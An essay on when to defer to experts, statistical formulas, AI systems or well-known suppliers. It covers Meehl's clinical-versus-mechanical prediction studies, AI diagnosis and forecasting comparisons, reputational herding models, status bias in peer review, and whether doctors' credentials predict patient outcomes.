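Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. The statistical method was at least as accurate in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. The book alarmed clinicians, and researchers responded by running many more comparisons.

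*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project covered 136 studies, on matters from medical diagnosis to business failures. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more.

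The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formulas, which weakens the case for deferring to specialists because of their seniority. The formulas often needed professionals to supply the facts, however, so this doesn't mean that laypeople would have done as well. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the formula combined 30 ratings, some of them vague impressions of the patient's character. It correctly identified 85% of the patients who didn't improve, while the psychiatrists identified 49%. The psychiatrists had apparently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them poorly.

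One reason clinicians can be less accurate than equations is that they are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built an equation to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the test scores in the same way each time. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that equations with randomly chosen weights did as well as the imitations. Meehl compared relying on clinical judgment to guessing the total for a pile of groceries by looking at it, when the clerk could add it up.

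Clinicians often reply that they can spot exceptions. Meehl himself had given the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, which an observer should obviously ignore if he knows the man has just broken his leg. Grove and Meehl accept that such cases exist but think that when clinicians depart from a formula, they are usually just weighing the same facts less well. They tentatively advise clinicians to overrule a formula rarely and only for a clear reason. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could do this successfully.

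Grove and Meehl also tried to explain why professionals went on rejecting the result, and gave six reasons:

- Professionals feared losing their jobs. If two supervised social workers could do the work of twenty, the other eighteen had cause to worry.
- Their self-image depended on the value of their judgment.
- They were attached to theories that added nothing to the predictions.
- They thought statistics dehumanised patients.
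- They disliked the idea of a computer doing better than a person at any mental task.
- Their training had taught them little about scientific evidence, and many had never heard of the comparisons.

Grove and Meehl thought poor education was probably the most important reason for the resistance. Explaining opponents' views by their motives can be unfair, but Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections first. Psychologists have since studied a similar reluctance, called algorithm aversion, in experiments. Hanson blames the clients for not asking about results, while Grove and Meehl mostly blame the professionals. Both could be right, since professionals have little reason to publish results that clients never ask to see.

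### AI systems against doctors and forecasters

The formulas in Meehl's studies could only combine facts already collected, but some newer systems decide which facts to collect. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and argue about them before agreeing on one. In the evaluation, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

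On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians who could look things up were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026), in a Korean news report on the study, adds that there were 304 journal cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right.

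This difference is large, but its size depends a lot on the conditions. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported an earlier version of the results, in which the system was right in up to 85% of the journal cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The ratio is about 2.3 against physicians with textbooks and internet search, and 1.7 on the emergency cases. Park also cites a criticism that hospitals would normally send cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or a team, so the generalists weren't the natural comparison.

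EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital that may help establish this. Still, the system was ahead in every version of the comparison, so a patient with a puzzling illness who was choosing between it and a generalist would have good reason to take its answer seriously.

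Forecasting has better records than medicine because everyone eventually sees what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

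The averages leave out big differences between forecasters. Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot, while a team of all 274 bots was about 12 points per question behind the professionals. So which AI or professional made a forecast is a better guide to its quality than whether it came from an AI or a professional. On another test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts the best AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

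### Problems with track records

Most professionals have no track record to look at, and a short record isn't much help. A doctor who is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 of any 20 diagnoses right, so a patient who saw the results of 20 cases couldn't easily tell an average doctor from an excellent one. She would need hundreds of cases, and somebody would have to find out the correct diagnosis in each.

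When a track record has to be compiled afterwards, someone must choose what to include. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* tried to judge how far to trust Yudkowsky on AI from his past views. After readers suggested a more favourable interpretation of one example, the author wrote that the example needed more caveats or should perhaps have been left out.

People can also improve their records by choosing easy cases. Suppose surgeon A succeeds in 90% of easy operations and 50% of hard ones, while surgeon B is better at both, succeeding in 95% of easy ones and 60% of hard ones. If A does 90 easy operations and 10 hard ones, and B does 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones, A's overall success rate is 86% and B's is 67%. A patient who compared only the overall rates would choose the worse surgeon. Hanson's incentive contracts could encourage surgeons to choose easy cases, because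 a surgeon who earns more for each success has a reason to turn the sickest patients away.

The usual way to compare track records fairly is to give everyone the same cases. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which clinicians could skip difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander argues that even a perfect score means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters' scores are mainly useful for comparing them with one another.

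Even on identical questions, a forecaster can score well by copying, without adding any information. Some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction market's current price, which is already a decent forecast. According to *The copier line* (2026), 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they saw, and none demonstrably did better.

Records also go out of date. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that this was probably true then but that AI systems are now close to the top humans. Formulas can become outdated too, as Meehl's opponents pointed out. Grove and Meehl replied that a changing world also misleads clinicians, whose judgment comes from past cases,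 and that statisticians can recheck a formula every few years. This is a good reply if someone does the rechecking.

A track record may also come from cases unlike the one at hand. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, while most people with high ferritin have a common condition. A system that is excellent at recognising rare diseases might suspect them too often in patients like her. Before relying on her assistant's record, she would want it to come from people with routine abnormal blood tests, and from the version of the assistant she is using.

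## The case for buying the well-known name, and the case against

A hospital that wants an AI system to interpret blood tests is in much the same position as the patient. Its managers would like to know how well a system has worked on patients like theirs, but often there is no such record, so they look at the supplier's name. Technology buyers have a saying, "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM". IBM long dominated the market for large business computers.

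### Where the saying comes from

Nobody seems to know who first said that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's collection of dated quotations, *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold*, is from a 1978 trade magazine that already called the saying conventional wisdom. In 1985, a Dallas newspaper called it a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s. Computer Weekly's *Should you get fired for buying IBM?* also dates it to the 1960s, but neither source gives an example from that decade. Horsfall (2018) wrote on a computing-history mailing list that he could find no hard evidence that IBM's Thomas Watson had ever said it.

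IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]* repeats an allegation that IBM's salesmen used the line on customers considering a rival. IBM apparently never put it in an advertisement, though one of its slogans was "At IBM, we sell a good night's sleep."

People were saying the same about Microsoft by the mid-1990s, and a financial website said it about gold in 2008. In 1999, a contributor to a database forum complained that the safe choice had gone from IBM to Unix to Oracle to Microsoft's NT, and asked what would be next.

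Gene Amdahl had a less flattering explanation for IBM's sales. He had led the design of IBM's System/360 computers, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Amdahl, Gene oral history*, he left in 1970 to found a rival company. Its first machine shipped in 1975, and the Computer Museum History Center describes it as a direct replacement for one of IBM's more expensive models. Amdahl said that IBM's sales staff responded to such competition by filling customers with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", a phrase the industry now shortens to FUD. According to the entry *FUD* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the sales staff promised good things to customers who stayed with IBM and hinted that competitors' equipment had a bleak future.

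Tech Monitor reported a speech from the late 1980s in which Amdahl said FUD was IBM's trump card. He also said that when he worked at IBM, he was always amazed at how many unreleased products outsiders thought it had. Amdahl was trying to sell computers to IBM's customers, so he was hardly neutral. But the tactic he described would take little effort, because a salesperson would only have to make the buyer think about what would happen to them if the rival's machine were worse, without showing that it was.

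### What a buyer gets from a large supplier

There are also good reasons to buy from a large company. The Jakarta Post's *Nobody ever got fired for buying from IBM* (2017) says that IBM's products performed solidly but usually lacked the latest innovations, and that its secret was to sell complete solutions where others sold separate products. A hospital might sensibly prefer a complete solution, because a slightly more accurate system is no use if it won't connect to the patient records, or if nobody answers the phone when it stops working at night.

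The supplier also has to stay in business. Suppose a small supplier has a 10% chance of closing in any year and a large one has a 1% chance. Over a five-year contract, the hospital has about a 41% chance of losing the small supplier and a 5% chance of losing the large one. If an unplanned replacement would cost the hospital $2 million, the small company's system has to be about $720,000 cheaper or better over the five years to make up for the added risk. A supplier may also promise to cover the customer's losses if, say, somebody sues over the product. This promise, called an indemnity, is worth little if the supplier couldn't pay.

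The more customers a product has, the more likely it is that one of them has already encountered a given fault. If a fault has a 1% chance of appearing at any one hospital in a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten hospitals will encounter it. With 500 hospitals, the chance is over 99%. A new customer of the larger supplier therefore benefits from earlier customers' experience, provided that they noticed the fault and reported it, and that the supplier fixed it.

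Earlier customers' experience with a well-known product is a weaker reason to buy it when the product is an AI system than when it is most other software. Users notice when a program crashes, but a hospital may never find out that an AI system missed a disease. That experience is also less relevant once the supplier has replaced the model.

### Status as a guide to quality

The sociologist Joel Podolny gave a more general reason to pay attention to a supplier's standing. Podolny (1992), in *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year, defined a producer's status as how much better people in the market think its products are than its competitors'. The model makes three assumptions, which Podolny (1993), in *Markets, Hierarchies, and Status Orders*, sets out:

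- Buyers can't observe a product's quality before they buy it.
- Status is a signal of quality, because it is harder for a producer of poor goods to acquire.
- A producer's relationships affect how closely its status follows its quality, since people judge it partly by whom it deals with and tend to keep dealing with the same firms.

Podolny calls the connection between status and quality a "loose linkage". Reputations take time to catch up with changes in quality, and whether they catch up at all is partly a matter of chance. Status also depends on other signals, such as a firm's clients and partners, which can be misleading too. Cantillan (2026), in *Why the Best Firms Charge Less*, repeats Podolny's example of American car buyers in the 1970s. Japanese cars had improved a lot, but most Americans didn't find out because they didn't consider buying one until an oil embargo changed their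 habits.

Podolny's main evidence comes from investment banks, which buy newly issued bonds and sell them to investors, usually in groups led by one bank. The head of a middle-sized bank told him that when Goldman Sachs invited the bank to join a group, half the time it hardly needed to investigate the company issuing the bonds. If a small firm without the credentials called, the bank would look harder. This saves money, and it is reasonable as long as Goldman Sachs does investigate. But if every other bank in the group relies on the leader this way, a bond issue backed by twenty banks may have been investigated only once.

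A high-status bank might therefore be able to charge less, because it spends less on persuading people. Podolny tested this on 2,782 issues of relatively safe corporate bonds from 1982 to 1987. He measured each bank's status by its position in newspaper announcements, which listed the banks involved in order of prestige. (Ten banks once withdrew from a $2.4 billion issue because 13 smaller firms were listed above them.) Higher-status banks took a smaller cut, after allowing for the size of the issue, the bond's credit rating and other factors. The gap between the second-ranked bank and the fourteenth was about 0.08 percentage points, or $80,000 on a $100 million issue.

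A famous name doesn't always cost more. But bond issuers would change banks to save a hundredth of a percentage point, which forced the banks to pass on their savings. A hospital that has connected a system to all its records can't switch suppliers so easily, so its supplier can keep the savings. The test also measured what the banks charged, not how well they did the work.

In the model, a high-status supplier does have something to lose. If Goldman Sachs had started selling bonds for any company that asked, other banks would have stopped trusting its judgment, and it would have lost the cost advantage that came with their trust. The maker of an AI system may be careful for the same reason, but less so when customers can't tell good work from bad, which is also when they rely most on status.

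### When the buyer doesn't bear the result

All of these are reasons a well-known supplier might be better for the hospital, but the saying about IBM is about why one is better for the person choosing. If the hospital's IT manager picks an unknown supplier, patients and the hospital get most of the benefit when it works well, but people will ask who chose it if it fails. Terence Tse and Sardor Karimov write in the *LSE Business Review* that, in their own dealings with companies considering AI systems, they often saw a team agree that a system was good while few of its members were willing to vouch for the purchase. They say the safe option is frequently to buy nothing, so fear of blame doesn't always help the famous supplier.

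John Maynard Keynes had noticed something similar among people who invest for the long term on behalf of committees, boards or banks. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he wrote that such investors have to do things that look rash to everyone else. Success only confirms their reputation for rashness, and if they fail in the short run, which is likely, they get little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

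Psychologists call the resulting choices defensive decisions. A manager makes one when they pass over the option they believe is best for the organisation and choose another that is easy to justify if things go wrong. Defensive decisions can be risky rather than cautious, as when a fund manager who thinks shares are overpriced buys them anyway because everybody else is buying.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision was, then asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

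The managers were reporting behaviour of their own that most people would prefer not to admit to, and bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed the survey on, so Artinger and his co-authors think the true figures are probably higher. That seems plausible, although managers annoyed about the problem may also have been keener to answer. The survey covered a single organisation and didn't ask specifically about choosing suppliers. One manager did mention staying with a very bad outside IT service. The researchers put this down to a lack of motivation, since finding a new supplier would have taken effort, so laziness can also lead people to buy the familiar name.

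Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from and didn't look for somebody to blame (the correlation was −0.31), but a survey can't show which caused which. In a later experiment, reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) asked 315 managers in a large organisation to respond to made-up situations. Defensive choices increased only when the team was unsafe for people who made mistakes and its leader also lacked authenticity. In what they describe as a first estimate, the researchers found that defensive decisions cost that organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue.

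Suppliers can also exploit buyers' fear of blame. SMB IT Journal's *No One Ever Got Fired For Buying…* (2016) accepts that trusted suppliers usually earned their reputations with good products, but points out that once customers buy on the name alone, a supplier can charge more and deliver less. It recommends that organisations examine popular choices harder than unusual ones, and review successful purchases as well as failures. Guy Ward Thomas, the venture capitalist who wrote the *Computer Weekly* article, goes further and tells companies to buy from start-ups. His firm invests in start-ups, and his examples are ones that did well, but a hospital also has to consider the ones that closed.

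### Why a sensible manager might copy a peer

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a mathematical model of managers who copy one another to protect their reputations. Economists call this reputational herding. In the model, managers can rationally ignore good information of their own.

Suppose two hospitals are each choosing between a famous AI supplier and an unknown one, and each supplier is equally likely to be the better one. Half of all managers are able, but no manager knows whether they are one of them. Each manager gets a signal about which supplier is better, perhaps from a trial. The able managers all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. The other managers' signals are guesses, which are right half the time. Anna, who manages one hospital, chooses first. Beth, who manages the other, sees Anna's choice before making her own. Later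 everyone finds out which supplier was better, and an observer, such as Beth's next employer, estimates how likely Beth is to be able. The observer assumes that both managers followed their own signals.

If both were wrong, the observer reasons as follows. An able Beth is wrong 20% of the time. When she is, Anna will be wrong too if she is also able, because they got the same signal, or if she is guessing and guesses wrong. This has a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so an able Beth will be wrong along with Anna 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of the time. If Beth is guessing, she is wrong half the time, and Anna is wrong 35% of the time whatever Beth does, so both are wrong 17.5% of the time. Beth's chance of being able is then

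0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.175) = 46%.

The same method gives the other three ratings.

| Result | How often, if Beth is able | How often, if Beth is guessing | Observer's estimate that Beth is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Beth right, Anna wrong | 20% | 17.5% | 53% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 17.5% | 46% |
| Beth wrong, Anna right | 5% | 32.5% | 13% |

Beth's reputation suffers badly if she is wrong alone, but very little if Anna is wrong too. She also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right with Anna. Able managers always agree, so any disagreement is a sign that at least one of the two was guessing.

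Now suppose Anna has bought from the famous supplier, and Beth's trial favours the unknown one. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, so each supplier still has a 50% chance of being better. If Beth copies Anna, her expected rating is halfway between 65% and 46%, or about 55.5%. If she follows her own trial, it is halfway between 53% and 13%, or 33%. She should copy Anna if she cares only about her reputation.

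On these figures, Keynes slightly overstated his point, since succeeding alone (53%) is better for Beth than failing in company (46%). But if able managers were right only 70% of the time, failing in company would give her 53% and succeeding alone 47%. His remark holds in this model whenever able managers are right less than 75% of the time, and choosing a new kind of technology may well be that hard.

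A clever observer might realise that Beth would copy Anna whatever Beth's own trial found. The observer would then learn nothing about Beth from her purchase, and her rating would stay at 50%. That is still better than the 33% she could expect if she dissented and the observer took her dissent as an honest report of her trial.

Copying Anna doesn't make Beth's hospital any less likely to get the better system, because the odds were even. It costs the hospital money if the famous supplier charges more. It also hides the result of Beth's trial from everyone who chooses after her. A third hospital will see two purchases from the famous supplier and may not realise that they reflect only one manager's judgment.

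### What the result depends on

The difference between 55.5% and 33% comes from assuming that able managers make the same mistakes. This could easily be true of people buying AI systems, if the best-informed of them all read the same test results and those results are misleading. If able managers' signals were independent, Beth could expect a rating of 45% whether or not she copied Anna.

For this reason, Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), showed that it usually doesn't. The tie at 45% depends on the two suppliers starting out with equal chances. Suppose everyone initially thinks the famous supplier has a 60% chance of being better. After the two conflicting signals cancel out, its chance is still 60%, and Beth can expect a rating of 48% if she copies Anna and 42% if she dissents.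 So a famous name could produce herding just by making a supplier the favourite.

Choosing the famous supplier is fine if the prices are similar. But the unknown supplier might be so much cheaper that the hospital should pay for the famous one only if it is at least 70% likely to be better. In that case, the hospital would want Beth to dissent, but she would still have a reason not to.

It also matters that Beth doesn't know how good she is at her job. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a formula for a manager who has private evidence that she is good. With the numbers in this example, including shared mistakes, Beth can gain by dissenting once she has reason to put her chance of being good above two-thirds, because observers can then take her dissent as a sign of confidence. The formula also allows for the opposite problem, in which weaker managers sometimes contradict their peers when they shouldn't,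 to look confident.

The model also assumes that everyone eventually learns which supplier was better. In practice, a hospital sees only how the system it bought performs. If the famous supplier's system is mediocre, nobody may find out that the other one was better, whereas a bad system from an unknown supplier is an obvious mistake. These figures therefore probably understate how safe the famous name is for Beth.

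Finally, Beth cares only about what other people think of her ability. Most managers presumably also care about their patients, and some would accept a worse reputation to get them a better system. Researchers have used mock juries in cases about medical AI to test how harshly people actually judge an unusual choice that goes wrong.

### Copying because others may know something

People can also copy one another without worrying about their reputations. In an information cascade, each person copies earlier choices because those choices suggest that others know something. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this in 1992.

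Suppose several hospitals choose in turn between the two suppliers, starting from even odds. Each runs its own independent trial, which is right 65% of the time, and this time the people choosing want only the best system. The first two hospitals buy from the famous supplier, and the third hospital's trial favours the unknown one. If the first two followed their own trials, the famous supplier has two results for it and one against, so it has a 65% chance of being better. The third hospital should therefore buy from it too. The fourth hospital learns nothing from that purchase, since the third would have bought the same system whatever its trial result. The fourth hospital and every one after it are therefore in the same position as the third.

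The famous supplier could end up with 500 customers based on just two trials. If all we know is that both trials favoured it, the chance that both were wrong is 0.35² ÷ (0.35² + 0.65²), or about 22%. A long list of customers is therefore poor evidence that many people checked a product before buying it. The list is better evidence if the customers have used the product for years and could have left, because by then they have their own experience of it.

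Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of copying is going on, and Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that either can happen without the other. One clue is whether the buyer is spending her own money. A doctor who owns a small clinic might join a cascade, but she has no employer to impress. Sharing information also affects the two kinds differently. The third hospital in the cascade would want to see everyone's trial results so that it could count trials and ignore purchases. Publishing the results would also stop Beth from hiding behind Anna's choice, but her hospital's board would probably have to insist on it, since a manager whose trial contradicts her peers has good reason not to share it.

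## Does high status go with being right?

The arguments for deferring to credentials and for buying the well-known name both depend on high-status sources being right more often than others. If they are, giving a famous name extra credit will usually help. Hanson's view predicts that people will give the name too much credit, and that performance measures, where they exist, will be a better guide. To test these predictions, researchers have changed the name on a piece of work to see how much people's judgment of it changes, mostly in peer review, where scientists assess a paper before a journal publishes it. They have also compared the results of more and less prestigious people, particularly in medicine.

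### The same paper under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how reviewers respond to an author's name. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Huber's team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a journal. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% agreed when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's.

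Smith's name might have attracted reviewers who already liked his work, which would have biased the comparison. So the researchers took people who had agreed to review the paper without seeing an author's name and randomly gave them one of three versions. The versions differed only in the names shown, and Inoua had written the paper with Smith, a Nobel laureate. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

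Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared two kinds of review for papers submitted to a conference on web search. Two reviewers of each paper could see who the authors were and where they worked (single-blind review), and two couldn't (double-blind review). Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a double-blind reviewer had a 30% chance of favouring a paper, a multiplier of 2.10 would raise that to about 47%.

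Reviewers at this conference could request papers, though, and those who saw the authors' names requested 22% fewer and leaned towards papers from top institutions. Some may have chosen a paper because they admired the author's earlier work, while a blind reviewer chose it for the topic, so the multipliers partly reflect who reviewed which papers. Huber and colleagues avoided that problem, but they tested only one paper, which had a Nobel laureate as an author, so their result may not apply to most authors.

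Tomkins and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 papers to the journals that had already published them, using invented author names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. Journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. The invented names and institutions may not explain the rejections, because nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers often disagree anyway. When a large AI conference sent some papers to two separate committees, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted in the first.

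Other studies have found smaller effects. In an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank on 1,498 papers, hiding authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions, but those from middling ones did better when reviewers could see who they were. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts, varied the author's university and country, and found only weak evidence of bias. A university's name may matter less to reviewers than a laureate's.

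### Whether reviewers are wrong to use the name

Ahujaa (2022), in *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions*, mentions the counterargument that prizes are one benchmark of quality, so a name could be a reasonable shortcut. Reviewers seldom rerun an author's analysis, and an author with a long record of sound work has probably been careful again. On this view, the blind reviewers just had less information.

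The experiments can't refute this. They show that the name changed the verdict, but nobody knows how good the finance paper was, so we can't tell which group of reviewers judged it most accurately. Tomkins and colleagues also leave open whether it is wrong for a reviewer to treat an institution's name as a clue to quality.

Neither experiment followed the papers up afterwards, which would have helped show whether reviewers give famous authors the right amount of extra credit. If they do, the papers that only just get accepted should turn out equally good whoever wrote them. If the famous authors' borderline papers fail more often when other scientists repeat the work, the credit was too large.

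The size of the effect is still suspicious. Replacing Inoua's name with Smith's multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about six, even though reviewers had the whole paper. If Yudkowsky is right that argument screens off authority, the name should have mattered much less to them.

A researcher's reputation also depends partly on earlier reviewers' decisions. If Smith's name helped get his earlier papers published, those papers are weaker evidence of his ability than they seem. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1968 that already famous researchers get most of the recognition for new work, which he called the Matthew effect.

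### Medical schools, exam scores and patients

Whether status predicts results is easier to test in medicine, because researchers can count deaths. Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking*, studied 996,212 older Americans admitted to hospital as emergencies and treated by general internists. According to the limbic, a medical news site, 10.6% of the patients died within 30 days, and the rate showed no pattern by the ranking of the doctor's medical school. Readmissions differed slightly, at 15.7% for patients of doctors from highly ranked schools and 16.1% for those of doctors from lower-ranked ones. Emergency patients rarely choose their doctor, so graduates of the famous schools are unlikely to have had much sicker patients, which could have hidden a real advantage.

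The ranking may measure the wrong things. Lincoln Daily News' *Don't pick doctors based on where they went to medical school* says the ranking is based partly on reputation, research activity, acceptance rate and students' grades, and quotes Tsugawa's complaint that it leaves out how graduates perform. Training abroad doesn't predict worse results either. In another large study by Tsugawa's team, reported by The Hospitalist, 11.2% of patients treated by doctors trained outside the United States died within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of those treated by US-trained doctors.

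Exam scores are a better guide to how well a doctor performs. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital patients, in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. After allowing for differences between hospitals and between patients, they found that patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all the patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 patients.

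Gray and colleagues also had these doctors' ratings from the end of their training, which predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often, but chance could easily explain the difference, and the margin of error excludes a benefit as large as 8%. This counts against one item on Goldman's list, appraisals by other experts. Exam scores apparently predicted patients' outcomes better than ratings from people who had watched the doctors work. Perhaps supervisors don't like giving low marks to people they work with.

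Two later studies found similar effects of tested knowledge. The American Board of Internal Medicine announced in 2025 that patients of hospitalists in the top quarter on its test for practising doctors had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covered the licensing exam and 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. Patients had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, about the difference between an average doctor and one who outscores 84% of the others. Both studies came from organisations with an interest in finding that their tests matter, so a study by outsiders would be welcome.

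Tested skill therefore seems to predict deaths better than a school's prestige does, but the advantage is modest, and none of these studies compared the two on the same patients. Over 30 days, the period Tsugawa and colleagues used, the relative gap between the top and bottom exam quarters shrinks from 8.0% to 3.5%, though it is still about three deaths per 1,000 because more patients have died by then. A patient's hospital may matter more than her doctor. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 12% of the variation in patients' risk of death to hospitals and 5% to doctors.

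Hospital prestige can be a good guide. *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* compared similar patients who had colon cancer surgery at hospitals ranked by *US News* and at unranked hospitals. Within 30 days, 2.13% of patients at the ranked hospitals had died, compared with 3.68% at the others, a difference of about one death per 65 patients. The magazine bases its hospital rankings partly on expert opinion, but unlike its medical school rankings, they also take patients' survival into account, so a high rank partly reflects a hospital's track record. However, *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* describes the evidence across different procedures as conflicting.

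Patients usually see a doctor's certificate but not the exam score behind it. The certificate leaves out most of the information in the score, because a doctor who barely passed gets the same one as the doctor with the top score. Abulela and colleagues found no significant difference between certified and uncertified doctors after allowing for exam scores and other factors. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, had already found no strong support for the assumption that certified internists' patients do better.

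That doesn't make licences worthless. Everyone in these studies was a practising doctor, so we can't tell from the results how patients would do with somebody who had never studied medicine, or with a language model that had only passed the exam.

### Famous forecasters

Famous experts can be worse than obscure ones at forecasting politics and economics. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he compared the predictions with what happened. A doctorate or long experience made hardly any difference to accuracy, and people forecasting within their own speciality did little better than experts from other fields. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues and tended to be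 less accurate.

Tetlock's explanation was that the better forecasters drew on many sources, changed their minds and hedged, while the worse ones explained everything with one big idea. People with one big idea make bold predictions and are more fun to interview, so journalists call them again. Fame may therefore not have made anyone's forecasts worse, and journalists may just have been choosing people who were already worse at forecasting.

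The questions were hard and often about events years away, so the result may not apply where mistakes show up quickly. For example, a surgeon with many patient deaths would probably have trouble staying famous. But the result fits the medical evidence fairly well, since exam boards reward correct answers while journalists reward a good story.

### How a signal can carry information

An exam score gives patients some evidence of a doctor's ability because a weak candidate can't easily get a high one. The economist Michael Spence turned this idea into a model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, but costs a more able worker only 0.5. To make the point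 clearer, Spence assumed that the education taught workers nothing useful.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 1 more, so she doesn't get it. An able worker would spend only 0.75 to earn 1 more, so she does. Education signals ability here only because it costs less able workers more. Employers then find that the educated workers are worth 2 and keep paying them that much.

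Now suppose an AI tool lets less able workers get a unit of education for 0.5 too. Everyone spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, and employers can no longer use the qualification to tell who is able. Asking for more education won't help, because any amount that puts off the less able will put off the able as well. But if the tool halves everybody's costs, to 0.5 and 0.25, employers can ask for 3 units. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 again and an able one 0.75, so the signal works as before. Making work cheaper is therefore a problem only when the cost for people who lack the ability falls close to the cost for those who have it.

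### Research papers that their authors don't understand

This may now be happening to research papers. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, thinks somebody who isn't a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics PhD thesis in a few weeks. In biology, Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, quotes Ran Blekhman's warning that it is now easy to generate a plausible paper without doing any research. These problems differ because the mathematics can be correct even if the author doesn't understand it, while a biology paper with no research behind it is worthless.

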